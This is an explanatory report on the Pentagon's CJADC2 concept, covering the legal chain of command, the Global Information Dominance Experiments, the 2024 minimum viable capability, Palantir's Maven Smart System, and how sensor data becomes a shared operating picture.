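# CJADC2, the Global Information Dominance Experiments and AI decision support for US combatant commanders

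## What CJADC2 is and who decides to use force

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the US Department of Defense's concept for connecting data from all its forces so that commanders can decide and act faster. "Combined" means allies take part, "joint" means several services work together, and "all-domain" covers land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" refers to it under either name.

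"Command and control" is a much older phrase than CJADC2. It means a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), Congress has traditionally split the subject into who commands forces and how they do it. Law and rank determine who commands, while the "how" involves radios, sensors, computers and, lately, AI. CJADC2 belongs to the "how" and gives no officer any new legal authority. Whether it changes who decides in practice is harder to answer, and requires knowing who is legally supposed to decide.

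### The chain of command

Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise.

Combatant commands run US military operations. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments recruit, train and equip the forces that these commands use. Of the 11 commands, seven cover regions of the world, such as Central Command in the Middle East, and four work across regions, such as Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. The President appoints a four-star general or admiral to lead each command, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The number of commands may soon change. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced a twelfth command in a speech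 at Quantico on 30 September 2026. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the principal military adviser to the President and the Secretary, and has a large Joint Staff, but commands no forces. The President may send orders to the combatant commanders through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the commands' activities, but this oversight explicitly carries no command authority under Title 10. The arrangement goes back to a compromise after the Second World War between those, including President Truman, who wanted the services to work together more closely and those who feared that a fully merged military would threaten civilian control. Congress clarified the chain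 of command in 1986, after failed or costly operations in Iran in 1980 and Lebanon in 1983 that some observers had blamed on confusion over whether the services or the combatant commands were in charge.

This matters for software because the Joint Staff and the combatant commands can look at the same screen, but a recommendation on it informs advice on the Joint Staff and can inform an order in a combatant command's headquarters.

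A combatant commander can order quite a lot alone, but only within limits set by others and in support of missions assigned from above. Under Title 10, the commander's primary duties are to produce plans for using the armed forces, to act as necessary to deter conflict, and to command forces as the Secretary directs and the President approves. Within the command, the commander may organize and employ forces as he considers necessary and may assign command functions to subordinates.

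### Five decisions

"The decision to use force" is really several decisions, which people at different levels make at very different speeds. It helps to separate five.

1. To begin hostilities. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the President commander in chief. In practice presidents have ordered many operations without a declaration. A combatant commander can't start a war, though forces under attack may defend themselves.
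2. To choose a campaign option. A combatant commander's staff draws up courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. The commander settles on one or recommends one. For a major operation, the choice goes up to the Secretary and the President.
3. To delegate authority through rules of engagement. These rules define what forces may do and under what conditions, and they determine how far down the ranks a decision can be made without asking.
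4. To approve a target. Targeting is the work of selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a response to each. At the end of it, somebody with the right authority approves an attack on this launcher or that building.
5. To fire. A pilot, crew or operator releases the weapon, or holds back because something has changed.

Suppose satellites show a hostile state moving mobile missile launchers out of their shelters. The President decides whether to attack and, from the combatant commander's options, chooses a limited strike on the launchers over a wider one that would also hit air defenses. The rules of engagement let the air commander strike launchers in open country but require approval from higher up the chain of command for any launcher parked in a town. An officer then approves a strike on a particular vehicle in a field. The pilot sees what may be a school bus next to it and has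 a few seconds to decide whether to fire.

Pentagon officials justify CJADC2 mostly by the need for speed. According to a 2022 Congressional Research Service report, they have argued that future conflicts may leave leaders hours, minutes or even seconds to decide, whereas doctrine at the time had air planners working 72 to 96 hours ahead. This is a good argument for speed in striking a mobile launcher, which will drive away, but a much weaker one for speed in deciding to begin hostilities. Unless an attack is already under way, a few more hours to think may be the most valuable thing a president can get. The Pentagon's public documents don't make this distinction. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) promises the ability to sense, make sense and act "at all levels and phases of war".

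Most of this AI is decision support, meaning software that informs, ranks or recommends while a person decides. Formally, all five decisions stay with the people to whom the law assigns them. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the "who" and the "how" of command become harder to tell apart once algorithms make recommendations to commanders who may not understand the information or process behind them. A commander who has a day to debate a decision with three staff officers exercises more judgment than one who has two minutes and a ranked list, even though both have the same formal authority.

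### From a slogan to a strategy

The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019, under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), because each service had built its own networks and these often couldn't exchange data. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes operations centers where data arrives from several systems on several displays, and analysts retype it into yet another system. People in the trade call this "swivel chair" analysis. The Pentagon also worried that most units lacked the data to find and hit large numbers of targets quickly.

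In January 2020 the Deputy Secretary of Defense chartered a cross-functional team, with members from the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands, to coordinate the work. The Joint Staff's directorate for command, control and communications took the lead on a strategy. Its director said in June 2021 that Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin had approved the strategy, and a public summary followed in March 2022.

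The strategy uses three verbs: sense, make sense and act. Sensing is gathering data from every domain and sharing it. Making sense is using that data, with help from AI and machine learning, to understand what is happening and what the adversary may do next. Acting is making a decision and getting it to the forces that must carry it out. For this last part, the strategy calls for planning and decision support applications across the whole force.

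The Pentagon added "Combined" to the name in 2023, though the Army and Air Force had already used the term in a two-year agreement in 2020. Demarest (2023), in *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*, quoted Margie Palmieri, then deputy head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), as saying that officials wanted to signal "that we operate and fight with our allies and partners all the time". She added that every solution had to include data sharing with allies from the design stage.

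The ambition shrank as the name grew longer. The early promise was to connect "every sensor to every shooter", so that any radar, satellite or drone could pass a target to any ship, aircraft or battery. Officials liked to compare the idea to Uber, because JADC2 would use the positions of targets and weapons to find the best match, as the app does with riders and drivers. The Pentagon's news service was still using the slogan in March 2022, when Vergun (2022), in *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control*, described JADC2 as "a system being developed" to connect any sensor to any shooter in any domain.

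Almost every part of that description is now out of favor. The Pentagon insists that CJADC2 is not a system. In briefings from 2020 to 2024, the cross-functional team said it was not an acquisition program for a single box or platform, a concept with one defined end-state, or "primarily sensor-to-shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard the old slogan as unrealistic and unhelpful.

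That comes from one unnamed official, and GAO doesn't give the reasons. But the objections were published well before 2025. Analysts had doubted the technology and the cost, especially whether any network could reliably link sensors to shooters while an enemy was jamming it. The Pentagon had built its communications around satellites and operations in the Middle East, where the jamming was light. A commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discussed the fully connected force under the heading "Looming Failure Sounds like Success". It favored helping different kinds of units work together when communications are bad, guided by what their commander wants to achieve.

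The 2022 strategy likewise calls for the force to train for conditions in which sensing and communications fail completely. It relies on "mission command", in which subordinates who understand the commander's intent keep operating when the links break. This is hard to reconcile with a plan whose value depends on every link working.

A thousand sensors and a thousand weapons make a million possible pairings, most of them useless, such as a submarine's sonar linked to a howitzer. If the goal is to connect everything, engineers also have no way to tell which link to build first or when to stop.

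The Uber comparison also leaves out authority. A driver can accept a ride without anyone's permission, but a destroyer needs permission to fire on a target that an Army radar has found. Analysts were asking who would give it, because commanders traditionally hold authority within one domain. Identifying the best weapon for a target doesn't answer that question.

Clark and Patt, of the Hudson Institute think tank, argue in *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2* that the effort failed to achieve its early ambition and began to make progress once the Pentagon reversed its approach. They had been publishing doubts about JADC2 since at least January 2021.

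### The 2024 requirements

In October 2024 the cross-functional team finished an initial capabilities document, a type of paper in which the Pentagon states what its forces lack and what might fill the gap. The document lists 12 functions, in four groups, that systems under CJADC2 should be able to perform. GAO published an unclassified outline, which is paraphrased here.

| Capability required | Functions |
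|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation across domains, services, intelligence agencies and allies | 1. Take in, process, store, analyze and display data shared between the Pentagon and intelligence agencies<br>2. Estimate the people needed and available in an area and spot gaps<br>3. Keep track of targets across domains and over time |
| Planning, including targeting | 4. Fuse the joint force's actions for decision-makers<br>5. Generate relevant courses of action and select the optimal ones<br>6. Integrate plans and actions with higher headquarters and other commanders |
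| Direction of forces | 7. Distribute control and manage authorities such as rules of engagement<br>8. Decentralize execution by sending mission-type orders to subordinates and partners<br>9. Monitor whether operations achieve their objectives |
| Operations with allies and partners | 10. Share data with them<br>11. Integrate what they can do into courses of action and recommendations<br>12. Inform and direct allied commands and forces |

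Officials in the military departments welcomed the document, but GAO judged that it still leaves the Pentagon without a way to guide spending or measure progress.

Most of the 12 functions concern moving and displaying information. Functions 5 and 7 concern decisions, and both are easy to read past.

Function 5 covers the choice of a campaign option. Drafting courses of action is staff work, and software that speeds it up raises no great issue of principle. But selecting the optimal one requires a measure of what is optimal. The plan that destroys the most launchers this week may use up missiles the commander needs next month, or hit something that makes the other side widen the war. GAO's outline doesn't include a measure. The full document may, since the team's papers contain classified parts. The US military has said it intends to keep people involved throughout its decision process, so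 Function 5 most likely means that software ranks the plans and a commander selects one. Even then, whoever chose the measure influences which plan the commander sees first.

Function 7 covers the delegation of authority. In a modest reading, the software shows which officer may approve which action, which saves time finding out. In a more ambitious reading, permissions change hands when certain events occur. The 2022 strategy leans toward the ambitious reading, arguing that new AI tools will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities" from the strategic level to the tactical edge.

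A senior leader decides in advance that if a certain event occurs, certain commanders receive a package of permissions. Militaries have long done something similar, and rules of engagement are themselves decisions made in advance. A human being still makes the decision, but perhaps weeks earlier and without knowing the circumstances. On the day itself, sensors and software would do much of the work of determining whether the event has happened. This is an inference from one sentence in a public summary, which gives no example of such a package. The summary also doesn't say whether the permissions would pass automatically or only after a person confirmed the event, which is an important difference.

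### GIDE and the Maven Smart System

The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) are trials, held about every three months, in which the combatant commands, the services and allies try out CJADC2 software on live data. The CDAO has run them since 2023, with the Joint Staff as co-sponsor. They led to the first working version of CJADC2, the "minimum viable capability", which Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced on 21 February 2024 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*).

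The Maven Smart System is command software from Palantir that combines data from many sources on a digital map. It supports both targeting and planning, so it is relevant to approving individual targets and to choosing between campaign options.

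## The experiments and the 2024 minimum viable capability

GIDE began with General Glen VanHerck, who had more data than his staff could read. He led Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters that watches for aircraft and missiles approaching the continent. In 2021 he told reporters that about 98 percent of the data from the early-warning radars went unanalyzed. Breaking Defense's *With dreams of JADC2, Pentagon relaunches AI-driven command & control experiments* (2023) quoted the remark when the series restarted.

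He also wanted to influence the rest of the Pentagon, and ran the experiments "to show what's available now, and to change culture", according to Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Head To Press DoD Leaders For AI Tools*. GIDE was therefore partly a test and partly an effort to persuade his superiors, and trials with that second purpose tend to feature the parts that work.

### Northern Command's series

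The first experiment, in December 2020, was a tabletop exercise in which Northern Command and four other combatant commands tried out AI alerts about the movements of a major power's forces.

All 11 commands took part in GIDE 2 over two days in March 2021. They used three AI decision aids, Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, in a worldwide scenario against two near-peer competitors, while a real NORAD flying exercise supplied live events. NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *U.S. Northern Command executes the second in a series* (2021) gives no scores for any of the three. VanHerck's measure of success was that all the commands had worked in one shared environment, combined with live flying, for the first time, which reflects participation more than the quality of decisions.

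GIDE 3 ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 in three stages, according to NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*. The commands first looked for earlier signs of an attack, then planned how to keep supplies moving while a rival interfered. Finally, they tried Matchmaker, a tool that offered options for deterring an opponent in a crisis or defending against one in a war. It came from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office. VanHerck mentioned the Panama Canal as an example of a threatened route but gave few specifics because much of the experiment was classified, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021). He claimed that the tools had cut a commander's decision cycle from days to minutes in some instances, according to Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’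 Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021).

Breaking Defense puts GIDE 4 in 2021 too. The Pentagon's later releases include it in their count without describing it.

Northern Command ran these events but didn't fund them. An Air Force office supplied much of the money and staff for GIDE 3. Then the series stopped for more than a year.

### Why the CDAO took over

In 2022 Hicks told the newly created CDAO, which had absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, to revive the experiments. GIDE 5 ran for four days from 30 January 2023, with participants at the Pentagon and at commands around the world.

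In the official announcement, Dietlin (2023), *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*, Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, gave two purposes for the experiments. One was to find the barriers in policy, security, connectivity and software design that kept the forces from sharing data. The other was to show that data and AI could improve joint work, from deterrence to targeting.

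The interest in barriers probably explains the change of host, though no official gave this as the reason. A general in Colorado could show other commanders a useful tool, but he couldn't rewrite their security rules or buy the tool for them. An office reporting to the Pentagon's leadership, with the Joint Staff as its partner, had a better chance of doing both. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, a former fighter pilot who had run the early series, also ran the new one.

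Strohmeyer somewhat overstated the novelty of the relaunch when he told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had never held an event "of this high level of authority, and at this scale", with all 11 commands taking part. The authority behind it was new, but all 11 had already taken part in GIDE 2 and GIDE 3. He also said the new series would cover precision strikes, logistics, the evacuation of civilians, and nuclear command and control, but did not explain what the experiments would do with nuclear command and control.

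### One cycle

The experiments are nominally held every 90 days. The CDAO held nine between the start of GIDE 5 and GIDE 13 in April 2025, or roughly one every 100 days, close to schedule. Their length varied a lot, with GIDE 5 taking four days and GIDE 6 more than seven weeks.

Each cycle starts with a problem, and each event, according to GAO, focuses on a particular mission or region and builds on what the previous one found. Plans therefore change quickly. In January 2024 the CDAO expected GIDE 10 to join Valiant Shield, a large Indo-Pacific Command exercise, but by late March it planned to use GIDE 11 instead. In DefenseScoop's *What's next for the US military's Global Information Dominance Experiments* (2024), Strohmeyer said he could predict the content of the next event, four weeks away, with 80 to 90 percent accuracy, the one after that with about 60 percent and the third with 40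 percent. He added that this was awkward for a department used to fixing its requirements in advance.

The team then connects the data it needs, using live feeds on the networks the commands use every day. A demonstration on invented data can skip the hardest parts, such as getting permission to read another command's logistics database or discovering that two headquarters record the same ammunition differently. However, live data from an ordinary day does not include jammed networks or bombed ports, so the planners still have to add an imaginary crisis to the real positions.

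Operators from the commands work beside engineers from the Pentagon and industry, with a deliberate division of labor. Daniel Holtzman, the CDAO's chief information officer, said in DefenseScoop's *How the Pentagon will advance its CJADC2 experiments — with allies — next year* (2024) that he doesn't tell F-16 pilots how to fly and doesn't need their advice on building a cloud.

Strohmeyer described a "metrics-based approach" for GIDE 5. According to CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance* (2023), his team would use the insights from those metrics to test the tools further in GIDE 6, in a sequence the office summarized as test, measure, optimize and field. The announcements don't name the metrics, so it's unclear whether the team timed decisions, counted errors, or asked officers whether they liked the software.

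Finally, the software stays with the people who tried it. GAO reports that tools from an event become available to users and that the CDAO recommends them for wider adoption. This is the most distinctive part of the method, because military experiments often end with a report and the unit goes back to its old system.

In March 2025 the CDAO added a smaller kind of event, GIDE X. GIDE 10 was a separate event, held a year earlier. Lindsey Sheppard, who directed the CDAO's command and control accelerator, explained the idea behind GIDE X at a Hudson Institute event covered by MeriTalk, a government technology outlet. Narrow integration problems, such as connecting one system to another, can hinder a big event if engineers haven't solved them first. GIDE X would deal with these problems between the big events, so that GIDE itself could concentrate on what it would leave behind.

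Releases on the early series called these "technology risk reduction" events, which is more accurate than "experiments". The CDAO chooses the problem, helps to build the solution, measures it and announces the result. It has published no comparison between a staff using the tools and a similar staff without them. Pentagon officials told GAO that the events had generally been successful. GAO repeats two unclassified examples, a tenfold rise in the number of targets that Central Command can handle in a day and faster logistics checks on candidate plans, and notes that other positive examples are classified. It lists no failures. This isn't evidence that the tools don't work, and when officers keep using software after an event, that suggests they find it useful. But outsiders have mostly officials' descriptions and very few results that they could check.

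GAO found that the organizations running GIDE and similar trials often collected lessons but hadn't shared them widely inside the Pentagon. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps runs its own three-month series, Scarlet Dragon, and its officials said other units struggle to copy the approach because nobody has written formal guidelines for it.

### Three focus areas

The CDAO sorts its objectives into three groups, which GAO calls command collaboration, joint kill webs and mission partner integration.

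The command collaboration focus area covers sharing data among the combatant commands and building tools that show risk across the world instead of region by region. For example, Indo-Pacific Command may want refueling aircraft that European Command is using. Each commander may be right about his own region. The Secretary decides between them with advice from the Joint Staff, and needs to see what each region would lose without the aircraft. This focus area is the closest to national decisions, and it produced the minimum viable capability.

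A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage. In a joint kill web, different services can carry out different steps, so a Navy radar might find a target that an Army missile strikes. The web also has several routes from detection to strike in case one fails. This work aims to find and act on targets faster.

Strohmeyer said integration with allies ("mission partner integration") had been a side effort in 2023 and became a focus of its own in 2024. The obstacles are often legal. In GAO's example, if Australia and Japan have both agreed to share data with the United States but not with each other, the Pentagon can't put them on the same network.

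In August 2024, Holtzman announced a test of this, which he expected to take place around the end of 2025. A British carrier group would sail through the areas of three US combatant commands, working with four international partners on the way out, and then make a similar trip back. He told a Defense One event covered by DefenseScoop that the difficulty was connecting a country "that wasn't a partner yesterday" without taking a year and a half to install a new system.

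A British carrier group did sail in 2025. HMS *Prince of Wales* left Portsmouth in April, sailed through the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean to Australia and Japan, and returned at the end of November. It is unconfirmed whether the US commands used GIDE's software to hand the ships from one command to the next, with new partners joining at short notice, which was the part worth testing.

### Which events took place

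Thirteen GIDEs had taken place by May 2025. GAO counted 12 in its April 2025 report, and a defense official confirmed the thirteenth to DefenseScoop (*CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom*, 2025). Most of the public record for 2023 comes from Martell's testimony to Congress (*Statement for the Record*, 2024) and DefenseScoop's *Indo-Pacific Command to take on bigger role* (2023), in which Palmieri of the CDAO said GIDE 7 and 8 would focus on Indo-Pacific Command. *Pentagon Concludes 9th Global Information Dominance Experiment for CJADC2* (Cooper, 2024) covers GIDE 9. The public record is thinner for the later experiments, and plans for GIDE 10 to 12 are easier to find than results.

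| Event | Participants | Purpose | Published result | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDE 1, December 2020 | NORAD; Northern, Southern, Indo-Pacific, Transportation and Strategic Commands | Try AI warnings of a major power's movements | None | NORAD and USNORTHCOM |
| GIDE 2, 22–23 March 2021 | All 11 commands | Test three AI decision aids in a global scenario | All commands worked in one shared environment | NORAD and USNORTHCOM |
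| GIDE 3, 8–15 July 2021 | All 11 commands, Pentagon AI offices, Air Force | Early warning, threatened supply routes, crisis options | VanHerck's claim of decisions in minutes instead of days | Defense One |
| GIDE 4, 2021 | Led by Northern Command and NORAD | Not disclosed | None | Breaking Defense |
| GIDE 5, 30 January–2 February 2023 | All services; all 11 commands, by Strohmeyer's account | Find barriers to data sharing | None | Dietlin |
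| GIDE 6, 5 June–26 July 2023 | All services, several commands | Test tools on a common data layer | None | CDAO |
| GIDE 7, second half of 2023 | Indo-Pacific Command, as planned | Pacific scenarios, as planned | None | DefenseScoop |
| GIDE 8, end of 2023 | Joint Staff and combatant commands | Complete the first version of CJADC2 | Pentagon declared the minimum viable capability | Martell |
| GIDE 9, February–March 2024 | Commands, with the Army's Project Convergence exercise | Share data between commands; try the new capability with field units | Team demonstrated common data services | Cooper |
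| GIDE 10, planned for April 2024 | All 11 commands and the Pentagon | Work on all three focus areas at larger scale | None | DefenseScoop |
| GIDE 11, planned for June 2024 | Indo-Pacific Command | Test a network for long-range strikes | None | DefenseScoop |
| GIDE 12, planned for fall 2024 | Britain, Australia and others, as planned | Prepare for the carrier voyage | None | DefenseScoop |
| GIDE 13, April 2025 | Joint forces in the Pacific, with Project Convergence | Move data over poor connections | Equipment stayed in the Pacific; team connected outside generative AI tools | DefenseScoop |

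GIDE 13 produced the most concrete result of any event since 2023. The CDAO left behind part of its "edge data mesh", equipment and software that pass data between units when communications are weak or intermittent. The office called the demonstration a success but didn't disclose how much data got through or whether anyone tried to jam the mesh.

The same event connected several companies' generative AI tools to working systems for intelligence, logistics, troop movements and strikes. In an internal document, the CDAO said this "significantly accelerates" the processing of complex information, but gave no figure. A defense official wouldn't tell DefenseScoop who had made the tools or what they were for, though he said the commands could keep using them between experiments.

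It is less clear whether the series still runs in 2026. The official said in May 2025 that GIDE 14 would take place during another exercise, Pacific Sentry. In January 2026 the newest item in DefenseScoop's *GIDE* archive was the report on GIDE 13, but in July 2026 the CDAO's *CJADC2* web page still described GIDE as "held quarterly".

Neither is strong evidence. Agencies leave old web pages up for years, and the lack of later announcements means little because the CDAO stopped publicizing the experiments long before the last confirmed one. In March 2026, its page on DVIDS, the military's media service, still listed the June 2023 announcement of GIDE 6 under recent news. The series may well have continued, perhaps inside other exercises, but nothing after GIDE 13 is confirmed.

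### Hicks's six-month order

The idea of the minimum viable capability came from software, where a "minimum viable product" is the smallest version that real users can work with. A company releases it early so that users' feedback can shape the next version.

In the summer of 2023 Hicks gave the CDAO until December to produce a first version of CJADC2 along these lines, and told it to use the GIDE events to do so. GIDE 6 was under way or just over, which left two more events before the deadline. The Pentagon declared the goal met during GIDE 8, and Palmieri disclosed this in January 2024. Hicks announced the capability the next month, calling it "real and ready now", reliable and "low latency", meaning that data arrives with little delay.

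She also said that for security reasons she couldn't reveal where it was or what it was for. The next day Martell and his colleagues declined to name specific applications or the regions where it might be in use. Officials published no user numbers, performance figures or list of software.

Officials' comments give a rough picture of the minimum viable capability. Palmieri told Breaking Defense that it was "largely a connection of existing capabilities" that shared data in new ways, with some new applications and data services added. Martell said it covered the uses his office had tackled first, "not all of them by a longshot", on the way to a data mesh, in which data stays with its owners but others can find and use it. Strohmeyer said in DefenseScoop's *What's next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability* that the capability was meant to let the combatant commands and the Joint Staff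 "see globally and act globally" to deter adversaries.

If a rival's bombers left their usual bases in Asia while its hackers probed European ports, two commands would each see half of the activity. In Defense One's *Pentagon bets $480m on AI-fueled intel platform* (2024), Palantir's Andrew Locke said leaders are usually informed through slides updated every 12 or 24 hours. With the new capability, both commands and the Joint Staff would presumably see the same current data and notice the coincidence sooner.

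"Act globally" is vaguer. The Joint Staff has no command authority, and a combatant commander can't give orders to another's forces, so the phrase most likely means that headquarters could coordinate moves within their own authority and prepare joint proposals for the Secretary.

The officials said little about AI. Strohmeyer credited the new insights to pooling the data, "AI aside" (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*). Palmieri's description doesn't mention AI. Hicks spoke of AI improving commanders' decisions, but as a general benefit of investment. The first version of CJADC2 may have mostly connected sources of data, and there is no public evidence that it recommended anything to a commander.

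### Real operations on stopgap money

Strohmeyer, the officer in charge, told DefenseScoop in February 2024 that the commands and the Joint Staff were using the capability "in current real-world operations". There is no particular reason to doubt this, but he gave no example, and the phrase could describe anything from a watch officer keeping the display open on a second screen to a commander moving a carrier because of it.

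In the same briefing, he said his team couldn't deliver the capability at the scope and scale it wanted because the government was running on a continuing resolution. Congress hadn't passed a budget for the fiscal year that had begun in October 2023, and this stopgap law broadly held agencies to the previous year's spending. Palmieri had been blunter in January. She said the CDAO's budget was due to at least double, and without that money the office couldn't make the capability "truly accessible". She also thought the commands still had to make what they did in the experiments part of their daily routines.

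Hicks called for the 2024 appropriations in the same speech in which she announced delivery of the initial CJADC2 capability. She said a combatant commander had told her that the advances he relied on from the CDAO were "dead in the water" without that funding (Clark, 2024, *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*).

A prototype that works for a few people can be both "ready now" and "dead in the water," and officials asking Congress for money have a reason to stress both the achievement and the shortage. Most likely, a limited number of staff had a working version by February 2024, but the Pentagon couldn't yet afford to give it to everyone who was supposed to have it.

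### Whether it ran on the Maven Smart System

No official has publicly named the software behind the minimum viable capability, but circumstantial evidence suggests that Palantir's Maven Smart System is an important part of it.

A prototype of Maven had been part of GIDE, and Palantir had provided it to a small group of users at the combatant commands from 2021, according to Defense One. In May 2024, three months after Hicks's announcement, the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $480 million over five years. The first users were to be the Joint Staff and the Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation commands, and the number of users would rise from hundreds to thousands. One of the contract's purposes was "global integration", a term Martell and Strohmeyer had also used for the new capability. Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defense growth, described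 the deal as taking what the Pentagon had built "in prototype and experimentation" into production.

The audience, vocabulary and timing fit, and so does a remark in GAO's report. Officials from several organizations worried about depending on one vendor because they had seen the CDAO using a particular contractor's AI software suite in its experiments. GAO doesn't name the contractor.

Some evidence suggests that the minimum viable capability and the Maven Smart System were not the same thing. A senior defense official told reporters in May 2024 that the Pentagon wanted to build on "the minimum viable capability and the Maven Smart System application", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon getting ready to onboard new vendors and applications for CJADC2 tech*. Listing both suggests that they were separate. Martell testified that the 2023 events had concentrated on a data integration layer,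 which passes data between systems, and that the CDAO had tried both prototype and commercial applications with it. The CDAO had promised that this layer would be "vendor agnostic", meaning that it wouldn't depend on any one company's products.

Most likely, then, Maven was the main screen through which many users saw the data, while the capability as a whole also included the CDAO's data connections, other applications and new procedures for working across commands. This inference rests mostly on a contract signed afterwards. The Pentagon could have bought Maven for everyone in May because it had done well in the experiments, even if it hadn't been the main screen for the version Hicks announced. The Pentagon hasn't released the list of applications used at GIDE 8, which would settle the question.

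## From raw data to a shared picture and early warning

In 2021, if a warning radar detected a Russian bomber approaching North America from the northeast, word went out by telephone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORTHCOM Presses Case for New Approach to Homeland Defense*, controllers had to call a command center, an operator there had to call whichever of NORAD's three regions was responsible, and only then would somebody call General VanHerck's headquarters. This took minutes, and a bomber cruising at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute. VanHerck wanted everyone to see the radar's report at once, on the same display.

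In most operations centers, the equivalent of the phone chain is the "swivel chair", where analysts retype data from one system into another. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress in May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, described "analysts swiveling between eight disconnected screens". Retyping is slow, and errors can go unnoticed. An analyst who enters a latitude of 46 degrees instead of 64 places the bomber more than a thousand miles too far south.

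Analysts work this way because the systems often hold data at different classification levels or in different formats, and only a person with the right clearances connects them. This also prevents AI from looking for patterns across the systems, because their data is combined only in an analyst's head.

More software doesn't necessarily solve this. Bala Selvam, a former Marine who became chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific in early 2025, found that many commanders there had bought tools that didn't match their tasks. In Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026), he describes hiding everyone's computers, putting up whiteboards and giving back only the tools that people missed. He first returned a spreadsheet and a slide, then Palantir's software when people complained about speed. This is one man's account of one headquarters,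 but it suggests that much staff work needs a shared table of information before it needs AI.

### From sensor to screen

The Pentagon wants software to carry a radar's report to every headquarters that needs it. HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities*, a summary of the 2025 budget request, lists most of the steps under a "data integration layer": taking data in, transforming it, routing it and delivering it across classification levels. The Pentagon requested $222.9 million for the whole budget line, which also covered GIDE and new command applications.

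How much radar data software can assess depends on where in the radar's processing it takes the data in. NORAD's air defense sectors had been working with a processed output that left out nearly all of what the radars collected. Northern Command instead fed the raw data into a program named Pathfinder, and VanHerck said in July 2021 that it could now assess 100 percent, according to the transcript in Military Online's *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021). But radar filters exist partly to remove birds, weather and other clutter, and he didn't say how many of the extra detections were aircraft.

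Next the software converts the report into a common format, with fields such as time, position, altitude, speed and source. This is necessary because a radar may give a position as a distance and bearing from its own mast, a ship may give latitude and longitude, and an intelligence report may be a sentence of English. The Pentagon had long wanted to settle data standards before sharing anything. VanHerck said his team found this unnecessary, because once the data was in a cloud they could pass it to any user. That may well be true for an experiment with a limited number of feeds, but GAO reported four years later that non-standard connections still limited compatibility across the Pentagon, and that the intelligence agencies and the military used different data standards.

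The software then decides whether two reports describe the same object. If one radar reports the bomber at noon and another reports an aircraft 40 nautical miles away at 12:05, this could be one bomber flying at 480 knots or two separate aircraft. The software compares speed, heading, altitude and any identifying signals, and either joins the reports into one track or keeps them apart. If it wrongly joins them, the screen shows too few aircraft, and if it wrongly keeps them apart, the screen shows too many. In a crisis, a headquarters that sees twelve bombers on its screen when there are six has a serious problem. The Pentagon has published no figures on how often its software makes either mistake.

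The software also checks what each user is allowed to see before it draws the track on a map, which the military calls a common operating picture and officials call a "single pane of glass". All 11 commands used the same one during GIDE 3. According to Stanley, European Command has since worked with the CDAO to turn the Maven Smart System into the "Decision Advantage Environment", which replaces the command's older operating picture. He said Maven had more than 50,000 users.

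Even so, the commands have used several operating pictures instead of one. GAO's 2025 audit listed separate data-sharing projects at eight combatant commands. Special Operations Command had its own operating picture, and Indo-Pacific Command was building another for long-range strikes, the Joint Fires Network. Officials at several commands couldn't explain how their projects fit into CJADC2. Maven may be absorbing some of these projects by now, but only European Command is publicly known to have replaced its own.

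### The data mesh and lost links

One approach to storing all this data is a data mesh, in which the data stays with its owners. Each owner describes its data in a searchable form and provides a standard connection, called an application programming interface (API), through which other programs can request it. If a company owns the design of the API, the government may not be able to connect other software to it, so the CDAO insists on open APIs.

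According to Cooper, Colonel Strohmeyer said during GIDE 9 that one command might hold logistics or munitions data in a program that only it uses, and that the mesh would let the commands share that data. A planner who asks how many missiles a depot has gets the depot's own current record rather than a copy held elsewhere, but gets nothing if the link to the depot goes down.

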